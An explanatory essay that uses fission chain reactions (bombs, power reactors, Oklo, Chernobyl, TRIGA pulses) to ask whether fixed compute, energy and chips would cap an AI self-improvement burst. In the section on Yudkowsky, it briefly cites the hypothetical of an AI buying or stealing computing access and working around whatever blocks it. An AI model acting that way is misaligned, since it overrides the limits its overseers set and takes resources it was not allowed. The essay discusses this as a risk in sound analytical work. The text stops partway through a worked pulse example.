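# Fuel exhaustion and self-disassembly in chain reactions, and whether fixed compute, energy and chips would cap an AI feedback burst

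## What sustains a chain reaction, what can stop it, and why AI is compared to one

In a chain reaction, each event sets off more events of the same kind. The best-known example is nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split frees more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Writers on artificial intelligence have made this comparison since 1950. Today they mostly apply it to a loop in which AI systems do AI research that yields better AI systems, which then do more research. Either process could grow very fast after passing a threshold. Physicists can explain why fission reactions end, often with most of their fuel unused. It is much less clear whether an AI loop would end in a similar way if its chips, electricity and other inputs stayed fixed.

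### Fission, multiplication and generation time

The variety, or isotope, of uranium that matters most for reactors is uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of the natural metal. When a neutron enters a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits into two large fragments and releases a few neutrons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?* explains that a reactor's heat comes from the fragments, which fly apart at high speed, collide with nearby atoms and make them vibrate. The fuel gets hotter as more nuclei split each second.

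Many of the neutrons never cause another fission, because they escape through the surface of the material or atoms absorb them without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1, when the assembly is called supercritical. A larger heap has a higher k because it has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller share of its neutrons.

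The multiplication factor, k, gives the growth per generation. A reaction that starts with N fissions per generation has N × kⁿ per generation after n generations. The growth per second also depends on the generation time, which is the average time between a fission and the fissions it causes.

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues ran the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground. It was a stack of graphite blocks and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Wooden rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held k below 1 until Fermi ordered the last rod withdrawn in steps.

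For most of the day, the neutron count rose after each step and then levelled off, as it does when k is slightly below 1. Uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, so new chains keep starting, and each chain produces 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions before it dies out. That is 100 fissions at k = 0.99 and about 1,670 at k = 0.9994. At k = 1, the sum grows without limit.

The last step raised k to 1.0006. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* that the radioactivity then doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, until Fermi shut the pile down. Those fourteen doublings multiplied it by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

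At k = 1.0006, one doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations. The pile doubled in two minutes, so a generation averaged about a tenth of a second. That is long for a neutron, because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fission fragments decay further. Counting only the neutrons that appeared at once, k was 0.9946, so the pile could not grow until the late ones arrived. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if the immediate neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been about 1,200 times faster at the same k, entirely because the generations would have been shorter.

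### How a growing reaction ends

A reaction that keeps multiplying in a finite heap has to stop growing at some point, and it can do so in three ways.

A chain reaction can run out of fuel. Each fission uses up a fissile nucleus, so fewer remain and k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, falls. A typical power reactor holds around 60 tons of uranium, of which about three tons are uranium-235, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The reactor uses up this stock over years, though it also makes some new fissile material as it runs.

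A fission chain reaction needs enough material close enough together, and the heat it produces can also break up that arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if the builders of a badly understood pile had left it running overnight, it would have grown more radioactive until the graphite caught fire or the uranium melted. In a bomb, the released energy drives the fuel apart until too many neutrons escape to sustain the reaction. This self-disassembly ended the nuclear explosions of 1945 with most of the fuel unfissioned.

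Feedback can also bring the multiplication factor, k, back to 1 or below. In a suitably designed reactor, k falls as the temperature rises. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says Fermi's team designed their reactor this way, so overheating would have slowed the reaction. Unlike the other endings, this one is reversible, because the fuel and the structure survive. As the reactor cools, k can rise again, and the reaction may settle at a steady power instead of stopping.

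Fermi stopped his own run deliberately, as an operator can stop a reactor. A company or a government might do the same to an AI project, but the three endings above don't require anyone to decide to stop.

Science teachers often demonstrate a chain reaction with a floor of set mousetraps, each holding two ping-pong balls. Dropping one ball among them soon sets off nearly all the traps. The Federation of American Scientists, in *You Don't Have to Be a Mouse to Be Wary of Mousetraps*, calls the demonstration misleading because slow-motion films show that flying traps, rather than balls, set off most of the other traps. High walls around the floor also return balls that would otherwise escape, so running out of fuel, in this case set traps, looks like the natural way for a reaction to end. With lower walls or wider gaps between the traps, too many balls would be lost and the reaction could die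 with most traps still set. The demonstration also has no equivalent of a reactor that slows as it warms.

### Where the comparison with AI comes from

Alan Turing compared minds and machines to atomic piles in the same article that proposed his test of machine intelligence. Turing (1950) was returning to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. An idea put into such a machine would be like a neutron entering a pile smaller than critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would probably keep growing "until the whole pile is destroyed". Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be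 supercritical too.

In this passage, ideas multiply, but the machine does not redesign itself. Turing told his readers that the comparison was not a convincing argument. He mentioned that the reaction could end with the destruction of the atomic pile, but he did not describe an equivalent ending in a mind.

The idea of a self-improving machine comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, finds the idea in Good's work as early as 1959. The name "intelligence explosion" appeared in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and human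 intelligence "would be left far behind".

Good named no point at which the process would stop, and he did not assume that the hardware was fixed. He wrote that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He also thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could make it ultraintelligent by spending twice as much. His account of the explosion therefore allows physical inputs to grow, so it can't be used to predict what a machine limited to its present chips would do.

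Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the Chicago pile in a 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He used the pile to show how a small, smooth change can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Pulling the control rod out another foot raised k from 0.9994 to 1.0006, and the reaction, which had previously levelled off, began to double. He asked what the "average neutron multiplication factor" of a self-improving AI might be.

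Five years later Yudkowsky described k as a return on investment for neutrons and sketched what different values would mean for an AI that invests its work in improving itself:

- If k is well below 1, the effort fizzles. Suppose that an amount of work w returns only log(w). Reinvesting the return gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms the series runs 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, so almost nothing comes of the second round.
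- If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to an economy that already compounds, and growth speeds up by degrees. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy comes to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
- If k is far above 1 even when one counts only the quick improvements, an AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to more computers, and gain a great deal of ability before anyone had built a new chip factory.

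He added in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also pointed out that bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out of the pile, whereas an AI pursuing some goal might look for a way around whatever blocks it. A shortage that would end a fission reaction could instead lead an AI to find a substitute.

The analogy between AI and a chain reaction concerns a single pile, which does very little until it reaches its threshold and then reacts faster than the people who assembled it can respond. As Grace (2015) explained in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, an article for the research project AI Impacts, it does not imply that AI will arrive as a sudden jump like the one nuclear weapons made in the history of explosives. The switch from chemical to nuclear energy caused that jump, because there was no source of intermediate strength between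 them. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Grace calculated that even if the weapons had gained strength evenly over that period, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The critical threshold therefore explains very little of the jump, and Grace saw no obvious equivalent in AI to the change of energy source.

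These writers were mostly interested in how a burst begins. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the easy improvements do "run out", but by then the imagined AI can design a new manufacturing technology and use it to build faster processors, so its growth continues. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* addresses the objection in an invented dialogue. One speaker says that every self-reinforcing process hits a limit, so the bricks must be safe. The other replies, "Just because there's a limit somewhere doesn't mean the limit is low." The reply is right that a limit doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't help us find the limit. Fermi could predict how his pile would behave because he had a tested theory of neutrons, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

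More recent work looks more closely at how an AI feedback burst would end. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) borrows the term "generation time" for the time one cycle of the AI feedback loop takes, and doubts that it can be reduced to nearly zero. Ord also distinguishes limits on how capable AI can become from limits on how quickly it can improve. A minimum generation time would limit the speed of improvement, but progress could continue.

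### The AI loop and what it runs on

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, the time needed to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, the time needed to build factories. With hardware fixed, only the software loop remains. If that loop alone made progress accelerate, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research, this requires that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than double software efficiency, a condition written r > 1.

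Parts of the loop already exist. Ord lists AI systems that have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments to improve models step by step. In a statement from summer 2026 quoted by Der Spiegel (2026), the AI company Anthropic said that fully self-improving systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

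The inputs to such a loop limit it in different ways, depending on how use affects them. Fissile fuel is used up because a nucleus that has split cannot split again in the same way. A fixed amount of fuel therefore limits the total energy released, however long the reaction takes.

Chips can be reused. A thousand chips supply a thousand chip-hours of computing every hour until they wear out. Fixing the number of chips limits the computing done per hour but does not set the eventual total.

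Electric power is a flow, an input that arrives at a certain rate. Without batteries, a data centre cannot save unused power for later. If it has a supply of 100 megawatts and each chip needs one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, it can run 100,000 chips at a time. Having spare chips would not raise that number.

Undiscovered software improvements are harder to classify, but they come closest to being fuel. Yudkowsky observed in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code and has to invent a new one each time. Economists describe a related "fishing-out effect", in which later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones. It therefore seems reasonable to treat undiscovered improvements as a stock that each discovery depletes, even though the improvement itself stays in use.

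Undiscovered algorithms are only partly like fuel. Nobody knows how many remain, whereas engineers can weigh the uranium in a reactor. The supply also may not shrink steadily. Yudkowsky gives the example of calculus, which made a huge range of other problems easier to solve. A similar insight in AI research would bring many further improvements within reach and so add to the supply.

A fixed supply of chips would not necessarily fix the speed of research. Ord expresses the amount of AI labour as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new program needs half the computing for the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Compute, or processing capacity, has not changed, but effective compute, which is compute multiplied by software efficiency, has doubled. The additional researchers may then find the next improvement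 sooner.

But researchers also need to test their ideas, and a test may take a certain amount of chip time no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. If better software cannot reduce that amount, a fixed supply of chips would limit the speed of progress but not how far it eventually goes. A shortage of discoverable improvements would limit the total, even if chips were idle. Each fixed input could therefore cap the total improvement a burst can deliver, only its speed, or neither.

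## Observed chain reactions: why bombs leave fuel unburned and reactors level off

The amount of fuel in a fission reaction limits the energy it can release, but the reaction may stop far below that limit. The nuclear explosions of 1945 ended almost at once, after roughly 1% of the fuel had fissioned in one case and perhaps 8 to 14% in another. Power reactors use most of their fissile uranium but take years to do so, and some natural reactors in Gabon ran for about 150,000 years. We know enough about these cases to work out what limited each one.

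### How much of the fuel fissioned in 1945

The burned fraction is the share of the fissile material that fissions. Calculating it requires the energy of the explosion, the energy a kilogram of fuel releases when it fissions, and the mass of the fuel. Physicists usually give the energy of a nuclear explosion, called its yield, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.

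The yield of the Hiroshima bomb is hard to pin down. A camera crew filmed the fireball, whose growth would have revealed the yield, but malfunctioning developing equipment ruined the film. *The Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Nuclear Explosions* (Malik 1985), a report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the surviving evidence. Heat and blast damage, gamma-ray doses and the radioactivity that neutrons produced in sulphur all gave estimates of about 15 kilotons. Pressure gauges dropped by parachute gave 16 to 17. Malik settled on 15, with an uncertainty of at most 20%.

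The bomb contained about 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki, and Subsequent Weapons Testing*. A kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 20 kilotons if every nucleus in it fissions. Reed (2017), in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, finds this figure already in the lectures that the physicist Robert Serber gave to newcomers to the bomb project in 1943. The calculation is then short:

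- 15 kilotons ÷ 20 kilotons per kilogram = 0.75 kilograms fissioned
- 0.75 kilograms ÷ 64 kilograms = 1.2%

Given Malik's uncertainty, the fraction of fuel that fissioned could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.4%. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Little Boy and Fat Man* gives 1.38%, within that range. Reed puts the fraction at about 2%, but fissioning 2% of 64 kilograms would have released about 26 kilotons, well above Malik's upper limit of 18. Part of the difference may come from what counts as fuel, because the 64 kilograms included some uranium-238, and leaving it out raises the fraction a little.

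The plutonium bombs burned a larger share of their fuel. Malik gives a yield of 21 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb, which held about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, so the same calculation gives 17%. That is too high for the plutonium itself, because some of the energy came from fissions in uranium outside it. The Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, which used the same type of device, provides better evidence. Its heat fused desert sand into a glass called trinitite, which trapped material that chemists can still analyse.

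Estimates of Trinity's total yield have risen from an official 18.6 kilotons in 1945 to 21 in 1963 and 24.8 ± 2 in a 2021 Los Alamos reassessment (Hutterer, 2022, *Revising Trinity*). For the 2021 estimate, chemists measured a tiny excess of certain molybdenum isotopes in the glass. Short-lived zirconium from the explosion had decayed into these isotopes, so the excess shows how many nuclei fissioned.

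The most recent estimate is lower and covers the plutonium alone. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, measured gamma rays from four pieces of trinitite for 7 to 11 days each to find how much plutonium and caesium-137, a fission product, the glass held. About 0.69% of plutonium fissions make a caesium-137 nucleus directly, so there were about 145 fissions for each caesium atom. One sample had 1.01 × 10¹¹ caesium atoms per gram, adjusted for decay since 1945, which implies about 1.5 × 10¹³ fissions per gram. It also had 1.52 × 10¹⁴ plutonium atoms per gram that had not fissioned. Dividing the fissions by all the plutonium, fissioned and unfissioned, gives a burned fraction of about 9%.

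Across the four samples, the fraction ranges from about 6% to 9%. The average yield from plutonium was 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. This is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that caesium and plutonium ended up in the glass in equal proportions. Caesium evaporates more easily, so more of it probably escaped. Nobody knows where at the site the samples came from.

Norman and colleagues accept 21 kilotons as the established total and cite earlier modelling that attributes about 69% of it, or 14.5 kilotons, to the plutonium. The device held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so about 12% of it would have fissioned. If the same share holds for the 2021 total of 24.8 kilotons, the fraction rises to 14%. The new measurement, taken at face value, gives about 8%. The highest estimate is nearly twice the lowest, but by any of them more than four-fifths of the plutonium did not fission, and some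 of that plutonium is still in the glass.

### Why the explosions stopped early

These explosions stopped while fuel remained because a chain reaction releases nearly all its energy at the very end, and that energy breaks up the arrangement that keeps the reaction going.

Suppose a chain starts with one fission and each fission causes two more. After 20 generations there have been 1,048,575 fissions, and 524,288 of them, just over half, happened in the last generation. The last five generations account for 97% of the total. For most of its duration, the reaction has released hardly any energy compared with what it will release if it continues a little longer.

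Losing the last few generations therefore greatly reduces the energy released. A chain that stops one doubling short of using all its fuel releases half the possible energy. Stopping three doublings short releases an eighth, and stopping six short releases 1/64, or 1.6%. The Hiroshima fraction of 1.2% corresponds to stopping between six and seven doublings short, and the estimates for Trinity correspond to stopping about three or four short. This arithmetic is rough, because in a real explosion k falls gradually, and a reaction that got close to using all its fuel would slow down anyway as unfissioned nuclei became scarce.

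Fission heats the material and creates enormous pressure, which pushes the material outward. Early on there is too little energy to move it far, but as fission releases more, the material flies apart and a neutron meets fewer nuclei on its way to the surface. If a ball of material doubles in radius, its volume grows eightfold. A neutron travelling from the centre then has twice as far to go through material one-eighth as dense, so it passes only a quarter as many nuclei. More neutrons escape and k drops below 1. Fissions continue for a few more generations in dwindling numbers.

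Serber told his audience in 1943 that this would happen. Since only the last few generations release enough energy to cause much expansion, he said, "it is just possible for the reaction to occur to an interesting extent". Reed notes that "interesting" is a dry word for an explosion that would cause vast destruction.

Self-disassembly can keep a bomb's yield far below what its fuel supply would allow. Multiplying the Hiroshima bomb's 64 kilograms of uranium by 20 kilotons per kilogram gives 1,280 kilotons, about 85 times the actual yield. That figure is a valid upper bound but a poor forecast. Even people who understood the mechanism were uncertain about yields. According to Hutterer, some Manhattan Project scientists expected less than one kiloton from Trinity, some expected as much as 45, and others wondered whether the device would work at all.

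### How a power reactor settles at a steady level

A power reactor contains far more fissile material than either of the 1945 bombs, and it releases the energy slowly. A large one produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it takes a little under six hours to release as much energy as the Hiroshima explosion. It can run at that power for months because its power levels off.

Engineers describe the state of a reactor by its reactivity, which is (k − 1)/k. Reactivity is zero when the reaction holds steady, positive when it is growing and negative when it is dying away. In most power reactors, heating lowers reactivity in two main ways:

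- Uranium-238 captures neutrons without fissioning, most strongly at certain neutron speeds. In hotter fuel the nuclei vibrate faster, which widens the range of speeds at which they capture neutrons. Fewer neutrons are then left to split uranium-235.
- Water carries heat out of the core and also slows the neutrons, as graphite did in Fermi's pile. Hot water is less dense than cold water, so it slows fewer of them and fewer go on to cause fission.

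Because of this negative feedback, a rise or fall in power tends to correct itself.

As a simplified example, suppose an operator withdraws a control rod far enough to add 0.001 of reactivity, and each degree of warming subtracts 0.00004. Power rises until the core is 0.001/0.00004 = 25 degrees warmer, at which point reactivity is back to zero. If the cooling system removes 10 megawatts for every degree by which the core is hotter than the incoming water, the reactor's steady power increases by the 250 megawatts needed to keep the core 25 degrees warmer.

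If the operator leaves the rods alone and instead doubles the heat that the coolant removes per degree, the core still settles at the temperature where reactivity is zero, but it takes twice the power to stay there. Something similar happens in an ordinary plant when the turbines draw more steam. The water returns to the core cooler and denser, reactivity rises slightly, and power increases until it meets the new demand.

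The amount of fuel does not appear in this balance. Two reactors could settle at the same power with very different stocks of uranium, as long as both had enough to reach k = 1 at their working temperature. The stock determines how long each can keep running.

### Burn-up and refuelling

Fissioning one kilogram of material releases as much energy as 20 kilotons of TNT, so a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat fissions about three kilograms a day, or roughly a tonne a year. Reactivity declines as the reactor uses up uranium-235 and as fission products that absorb neutrons accumulate. The strongest absorber, xenon-135, builds up within hours of starting the reactor, while others take months.

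Operators prepare for this decline by starting with more fuel than the reactor needs to reach k = 1. Control rods and other absorbers offset the surplus, and operators gradually remove them as the fuel burns. Once no useful absorber is left to remove, the reactor can no longer sustain full power, even though it still contains fissile material.

Fresh fuel for such a reactor is typically 3 to 5% uranium-235, and used fuel is a little under 1%. The reactor therefore uses up most of the original uranium-235, while the Hiroshima bomb used up about 1% of its uranium. The reactor also makes plutonium from uranium-238 and fissions part of that plutonium, so some of its energy comes from material that was not fissile at the start.

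Operators usually shut the reactor down every 18 to 24 months, replace about a third of the fuel and start it again. A load of fuel limits how much energy the reactor can produce in one run, but not over its lifetime, which can last decades if operators keep adding uranium. Similarly, a fixed number of chips would limit an AI burst only until new chips arrived.

### Oklo, a reactor that regulated itself and ran down

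Negative feedback can arise in a reactor that nobody designed. In May 1972 a worker at a French fuel plant found that uranium from the Oklo deposit in Gabon contained 0.717% uranium-235, compared with 0.720% in natural uranium everywhere else. According to Scientific American's *The Workings of an Ancient Nuclear Reactor* (2005), by one of the scientists who later studied the site, further tests showed that some 200 kilograms of uranium-235 were missing from at least one part of the mine. Large amounts of fission products in the ore showed that the cause was a chain reaction, which had started there on its own around two billion years ago.

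Investigators found 16 reactor zones at Oklo and the neighbouring Okelobondo mine. A chain reaction could not start in natural uranium ore today. But uranium-235 decays about six times faster than uranium-238, so two billion years ago it made up around 3% of natural uranium, close to the level in modern reactor fuel. The ore bodies were large enough for neutrons to meet other uranium nuclei before they escaped, and the rock contained little that would absorb them. Groundwater seeped through and slowed the neutrons.

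The groundwater probably also controlled the reaction. As the ore heated up, the water boiled away. Without water the neutrons were too fast to keep the reaction going, so k fell below 1 and the ore cooled. Then the water came back and fission resumed.

Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva (2004), in *Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor*, worked out the timing from xenon gas in a small slice of rock. Fission produces several isotopes of xenon, but indirectly, through radioactive elements that decay at different rates. Xenon-136 begins to appear about a minute after fission starts, xenon-134 about an hour later, and xenon-131 and xenon-132 only after some days. Most of the gas was in grains of aluminium phosphate, a mineral that contains no uranium. These grains probably formed as the hot water cooled, so the xenon that appeared early, while the rock was still hot, mostly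 escaped. The elements that would later decay into the other isotopes were still there and were trapped as the grains grew. The mixture of isotopes therefore indicates how long the reactor stayed hot.

The researchers calculated the mixture that different lengths of the active period and the cooling after it would produce. They found that one combination, 30 minutes on and at least two and a half hours off, matched the proportions of xenon-131, xenon-132 and xenon-134.

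That match is less impressive than it may sound, because the calculation had two adjustable quantities and only two ratios to fit. A third ratio, involving xenon-129, did not agree, though the researchers could reconcile it by assuming that 37% of its parent, iodine-129, had leaked out of the mineral since the reactor stopped. This is plausible, because iodine-129 takes millions of years to decay and its compounds dissolve in water. The samples also came from a single zone. However, Kuroda estimated from xenon data in *The pre-Fermi natural reactor* that the off period lasted about two to three hours, a similar result. The times also resemble the rhythm of some geysers, as expected if boiling water was responsible.

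An older rival explanation is that the reaction may have burned away strong neutron absorbers in the ore at one edge while it used up uranium at the other, so that the active region would have moved slowly along the deposit. Meshik and colleagues take the short cycle as evidence for water, since burning through absorbers would not switch a reactor off and on every three hours. Both processes could have been at work, with water controlling the three-hour cycle and the slow loss of absorbers affecting which parts of the ore were active over much longer periods.

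Altogether the reactors consumed more than five tons of uranium-235 and released about 15,000 megawatt-years of energy over about 150,000 years, an average of 100 kilowatts. A modern power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would release that much energy in five years. None of the natural reactors exploded or melted down. If a zone followed the three-hour cycle, it was active for a sixth of the time, so its power while running was about six times its average.

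Boiling only paused the reaction at Oklo, because the water always came back. The encyclopedia article *Natural nuclear fission reactor* attributes the reaction's end to dwindling fissile material and a build-up of neutron absorbers. A power reactor's run ends for the same reasons, but operators can then replace the fuel.

### Chernobyl, where boiling made the reaction grow

Boiling water slowed the reaction at Oklo but sped it up at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine. The reactor that exploded there on 26 April 1986 used graphite blocks to slow its neutrons and water in separate channels to carry off the heat. Because the graphite did most of the slowing, the water mainly affected the neutrons by absorbing some of them. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, and reactivity went up.

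As usual, the uranium-238 in the fuel also captured more neutrons as it got hotter. At normal power this was enough to keep the overall feedback negative. Below about a fifth of full power, the steam effect could outweigh this one, and then any increase in power produced more steam, which increased power further.

On the night of the accident, the operators were running the reactor at about 6% of full power to test the electricity supply to its pumps. Xenon-135 had built up after an earlier drop in power, so they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going. Withdrawing them strengthened the steam effect and left very little absorber in the core. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to move in but needed about 18 seconds to travel the full distance. The rods also had graphite sections below the absorbing part, which pushed water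 out of the bottom of the core as they came down and raised reactivity there for a few seconds.

By most estimates, power surged within seconds to at least ten times the normal maximum. The fuel broke up, a sudden burst of steam ruptured the channels, and explosions destroyed the core, though investigators still disagree about what caused the second, larger one. The fuel and graphite were then no longer arranged in a way that could sustain a chain reaction, so the surge ended. Most of the core's uranium, about 190 tonnes before the accident, remained in the wrecked building.

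The surge released far less energy than a bomb, because a reactor core comes apart long before its fuel can release that much. But it stopped in much the same way as the explosions of 1945, by destroying what sustained it. In each case, the physical limit did not protect anyone nearby.

The direction of the feedback depended on the reactor's design and on how the operators ran it. After the accident, engineers reduced the effect of steam and made shutdown faster in the other reactors of this type by using more highly enriched fuel, adding absorbers to the core and changing the control rods. Several of these reactors produced electricity for decades afterward.

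### What limited the total, the power and the duration

The four cases differ in which limit they reached first.

| Case | What limited the total energy | What limited the power | What set the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions of 1945 | Expansion of the fuel | Only the expansion of the fuel | Time until the fuel had spread too far |
| Power reactor, one load of fuel | Fissile material and build-up of absorbers | Temperature feedback and the rate of cooling | Usable energy in the fuel divided by power |
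| Oklo | Fissile material and build-up of absorbers | Boiling and return of groundwater | Usable energy in the ore divided by average power |
| Chernobyl surge | Destruction of the core | Only the destruction of the core | Time until the core broke up |

In a power reactor and at Oklo, the limit on power was separate from the limit on total energy released. Halving the rate of cooling would roughly halve a reactor's power, but the same fuel would last about twice as long and release about the same energy. In the explosions and at Chernobyl, a single event limited both, and most of the fuel was left over.

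In AI, a fixed number of chips looks more like a reactor's fixed cooling system than a fixed load of fuel. The analogy is weak in one important way, because an AI system might write software that makes better use of its chips, while a reactor cannot improve its own cooling.

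## Reactor experiments: a burst that ends itself

Operators of some research reactors can set off a short burst of fission on purpose, let the reactor's own heat end it, and record the power as it rises and falls. They can then change the starting conditions slightly and repeat the experiment a quarter of an hour later, which nobody can do with the Chernobyl accident or the explosions of 1945. A short calculation predicts how much energy each burst releases, and researchers can judge how accurate it is from decades of measurements.

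### Prompt and delayed neutrons

This section's example is the TRIGA, a small research reactor that General Atomics developed in the 1950s. Prompt neutrons, which appear at the moment of fission, last about 43 microseconds in a TRIGA before they escape or an atom absorbs them. About 0.7% of the neutrons are delayed, like those that slowed the growth of Fermi's pile, and appear about ten seconds later on average, according to Ravnik's *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*.

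If an operator adds 0.0035 of reactivity, half the delayed fraction, the reaction still depends on the delayed neutrons. Power then takes several seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), which leaves time to push a control rod back in. If the operator adds 0.007, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone. Above that threshold, their 43-microsecond lifetime determines how fast power grows.

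Engineers therefore measure reactivity in dollars, with one dollar equal to the delayed fraction. The prompt excess, x, is the reactivity above one dollar. At two dollars, x is 0.007, and power grows by a factor of e about every 6 milliseconds (43 microseconds ÷ 0.007). That is roughly a thousand times faster than at half a dollar, for only four times the reactivity. No operator can react in 6 milliseconds, and a motor-driven rod could barely begin to move, so something already in the core has to end the burst.

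### How operators pulse a TRIGA

In the routine Ravnik describes, the operators first bring the reactor to k = 1 at low power, around 100 watts, with a special control rod called the transient rod fully inserted. They set a mechanical stop that limits how far this rod can travel, and so how much reactivity its removal will add. Compressed air then shoots the rod up to the stop in about a tenth of a second. The power climbs exponentially, peaks at hundreds of megawatts or more, and collapses, all within about a second of the firing signal. The operators let the fuel cool for about 15 minutes before the next pulse.

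The fuel itself ends the burst. The control system also drops the other rods into the core, but only about five seconds after the pulse, when the burst is long over. The fuel is a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride, so much of the hydrogen that slows the neutrons is inside the fuel and heats up with it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's training module *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, the main effect comes from this hydrogen, whose atoms vibrate more when hot and can pass energy to slow neutrons that hit them. Uranium-235 absorbs faster neutrons less readily, so more of them leave the fuel and end up in the surrounding water or metal.

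Uranium-238 also captures more neutrons when it is hot, as it does in a power reactor. Svajger, Calic and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Evaluation of reactor pulse experiments* that this second effect, called Doppler broadening, supplies 15 to 30% of the feedback in a Slovenian TRIGA. Both effects can act during the burst because neither requires heat to travel from the fuel to the water. The whole burst takes a few hundredths of a second, and heat needs longer than that to leave the fuel.

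### The Nordheim-Fuchs model

The standard description of such a pulse takes its name from the physicists Lothar Nordheim and Klaus Fuchs. It is simple enough to solve on paper because it assumes that:

- the rod is out before the fuel has warmed noticeably
- delayed neutrons add nothing during the burst
- all the heat stays in the fuel
- every unit of energy released lowers reactivity by the same amount, g
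- the power in every part of the core rises and falls together.

Let P be the power, E the energy released so far, x the prompt excess at the start and L the neutron lifetime.

1. After the fissions have released energy E, the prompt excess has fallen from x to x − gE.
2. In each neutron lifetime, power changes by the fraction x − gE. Its rate of change is therefore dP/dt = (x − gE)P/L. While E is still tiny, this is plain exponential growth, by a factor of e in every interval L/x.
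3. Power is the rate at which energy comes out, so P = dE/dt. Dividing dP/dt by dE/dt removes time from the problem and leaves dP/dE = (x − gE)/L.
4. Integrating from a start at which power and energy are both close to zero gives P = (xE − gE²/2)/L.

The plot of power against energy is a symmetrical arch. It starts at zero, peaks at x²/(2gL) when E = x/g, and returns to zero when E = 2x/g.

Power peaks at the balance point, where the heat has just cancelled the prompt excess. The burst continues past this point because each generation of fissions is still about as large as the one before. These fissions keep heating the fuel, which makes the prompt excess negative, and the power falls. The reactor releases as much energy after the peak as before it, so the burst ends at twice the energy needed for balance, with the prompt excess at −x.

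The formula for the total, 2x/g, does not include the amount of fissile material, and neither does the balance that sets a power reactor's steady level. The fuel's mass still affects the total indirectly, because a heavier core warms less for each megajoule it absorbs, which makes g smaller and the burst larger.

The total energy released also doesn't depend on the neutron lifetime, though the peak power does. General Atomics made a second type of TRIGA fuel with more uranium-235 and some erbium, a neutron absorber. Its neutron lifetime is about 19 microseconds, against 39 for the standard fuel in the same comparison. For the same reactivity insertion and the same feedback, the faster generations should make the power peak about twice as high in a pulse about half as long. The IAEA notes that the shorter lifetime doesn't change the energy released or the temperature the fuel reaches.

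Substituting the result back into P = dE/dt gives dE/dt = (x/L) × E × (1 − gE/2x). This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows exponentially until it approaches a ceiling. Here the ceiling on E is 2x/g, which an experimenter can calculate before firing the rod, but nobody can yet calculate the ceiling for software growth in advance.

### One pulse in numbers

The IAEA module reproduces the record of a TRIGA pulse from 9 January 2003, in which the transient rod added 1.994 dollars of reactivity. For a typical reactor of this kind, the module lists a delayed neutron fraction of 0.0070, a neutron lifetime of 43 microseconds, and a reactivity loss of 0.0001 for each degree the fuel warms.

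The prompt excess is the part beyond one dollar, so x = 0.994 × 0.0070 = 0.00696.

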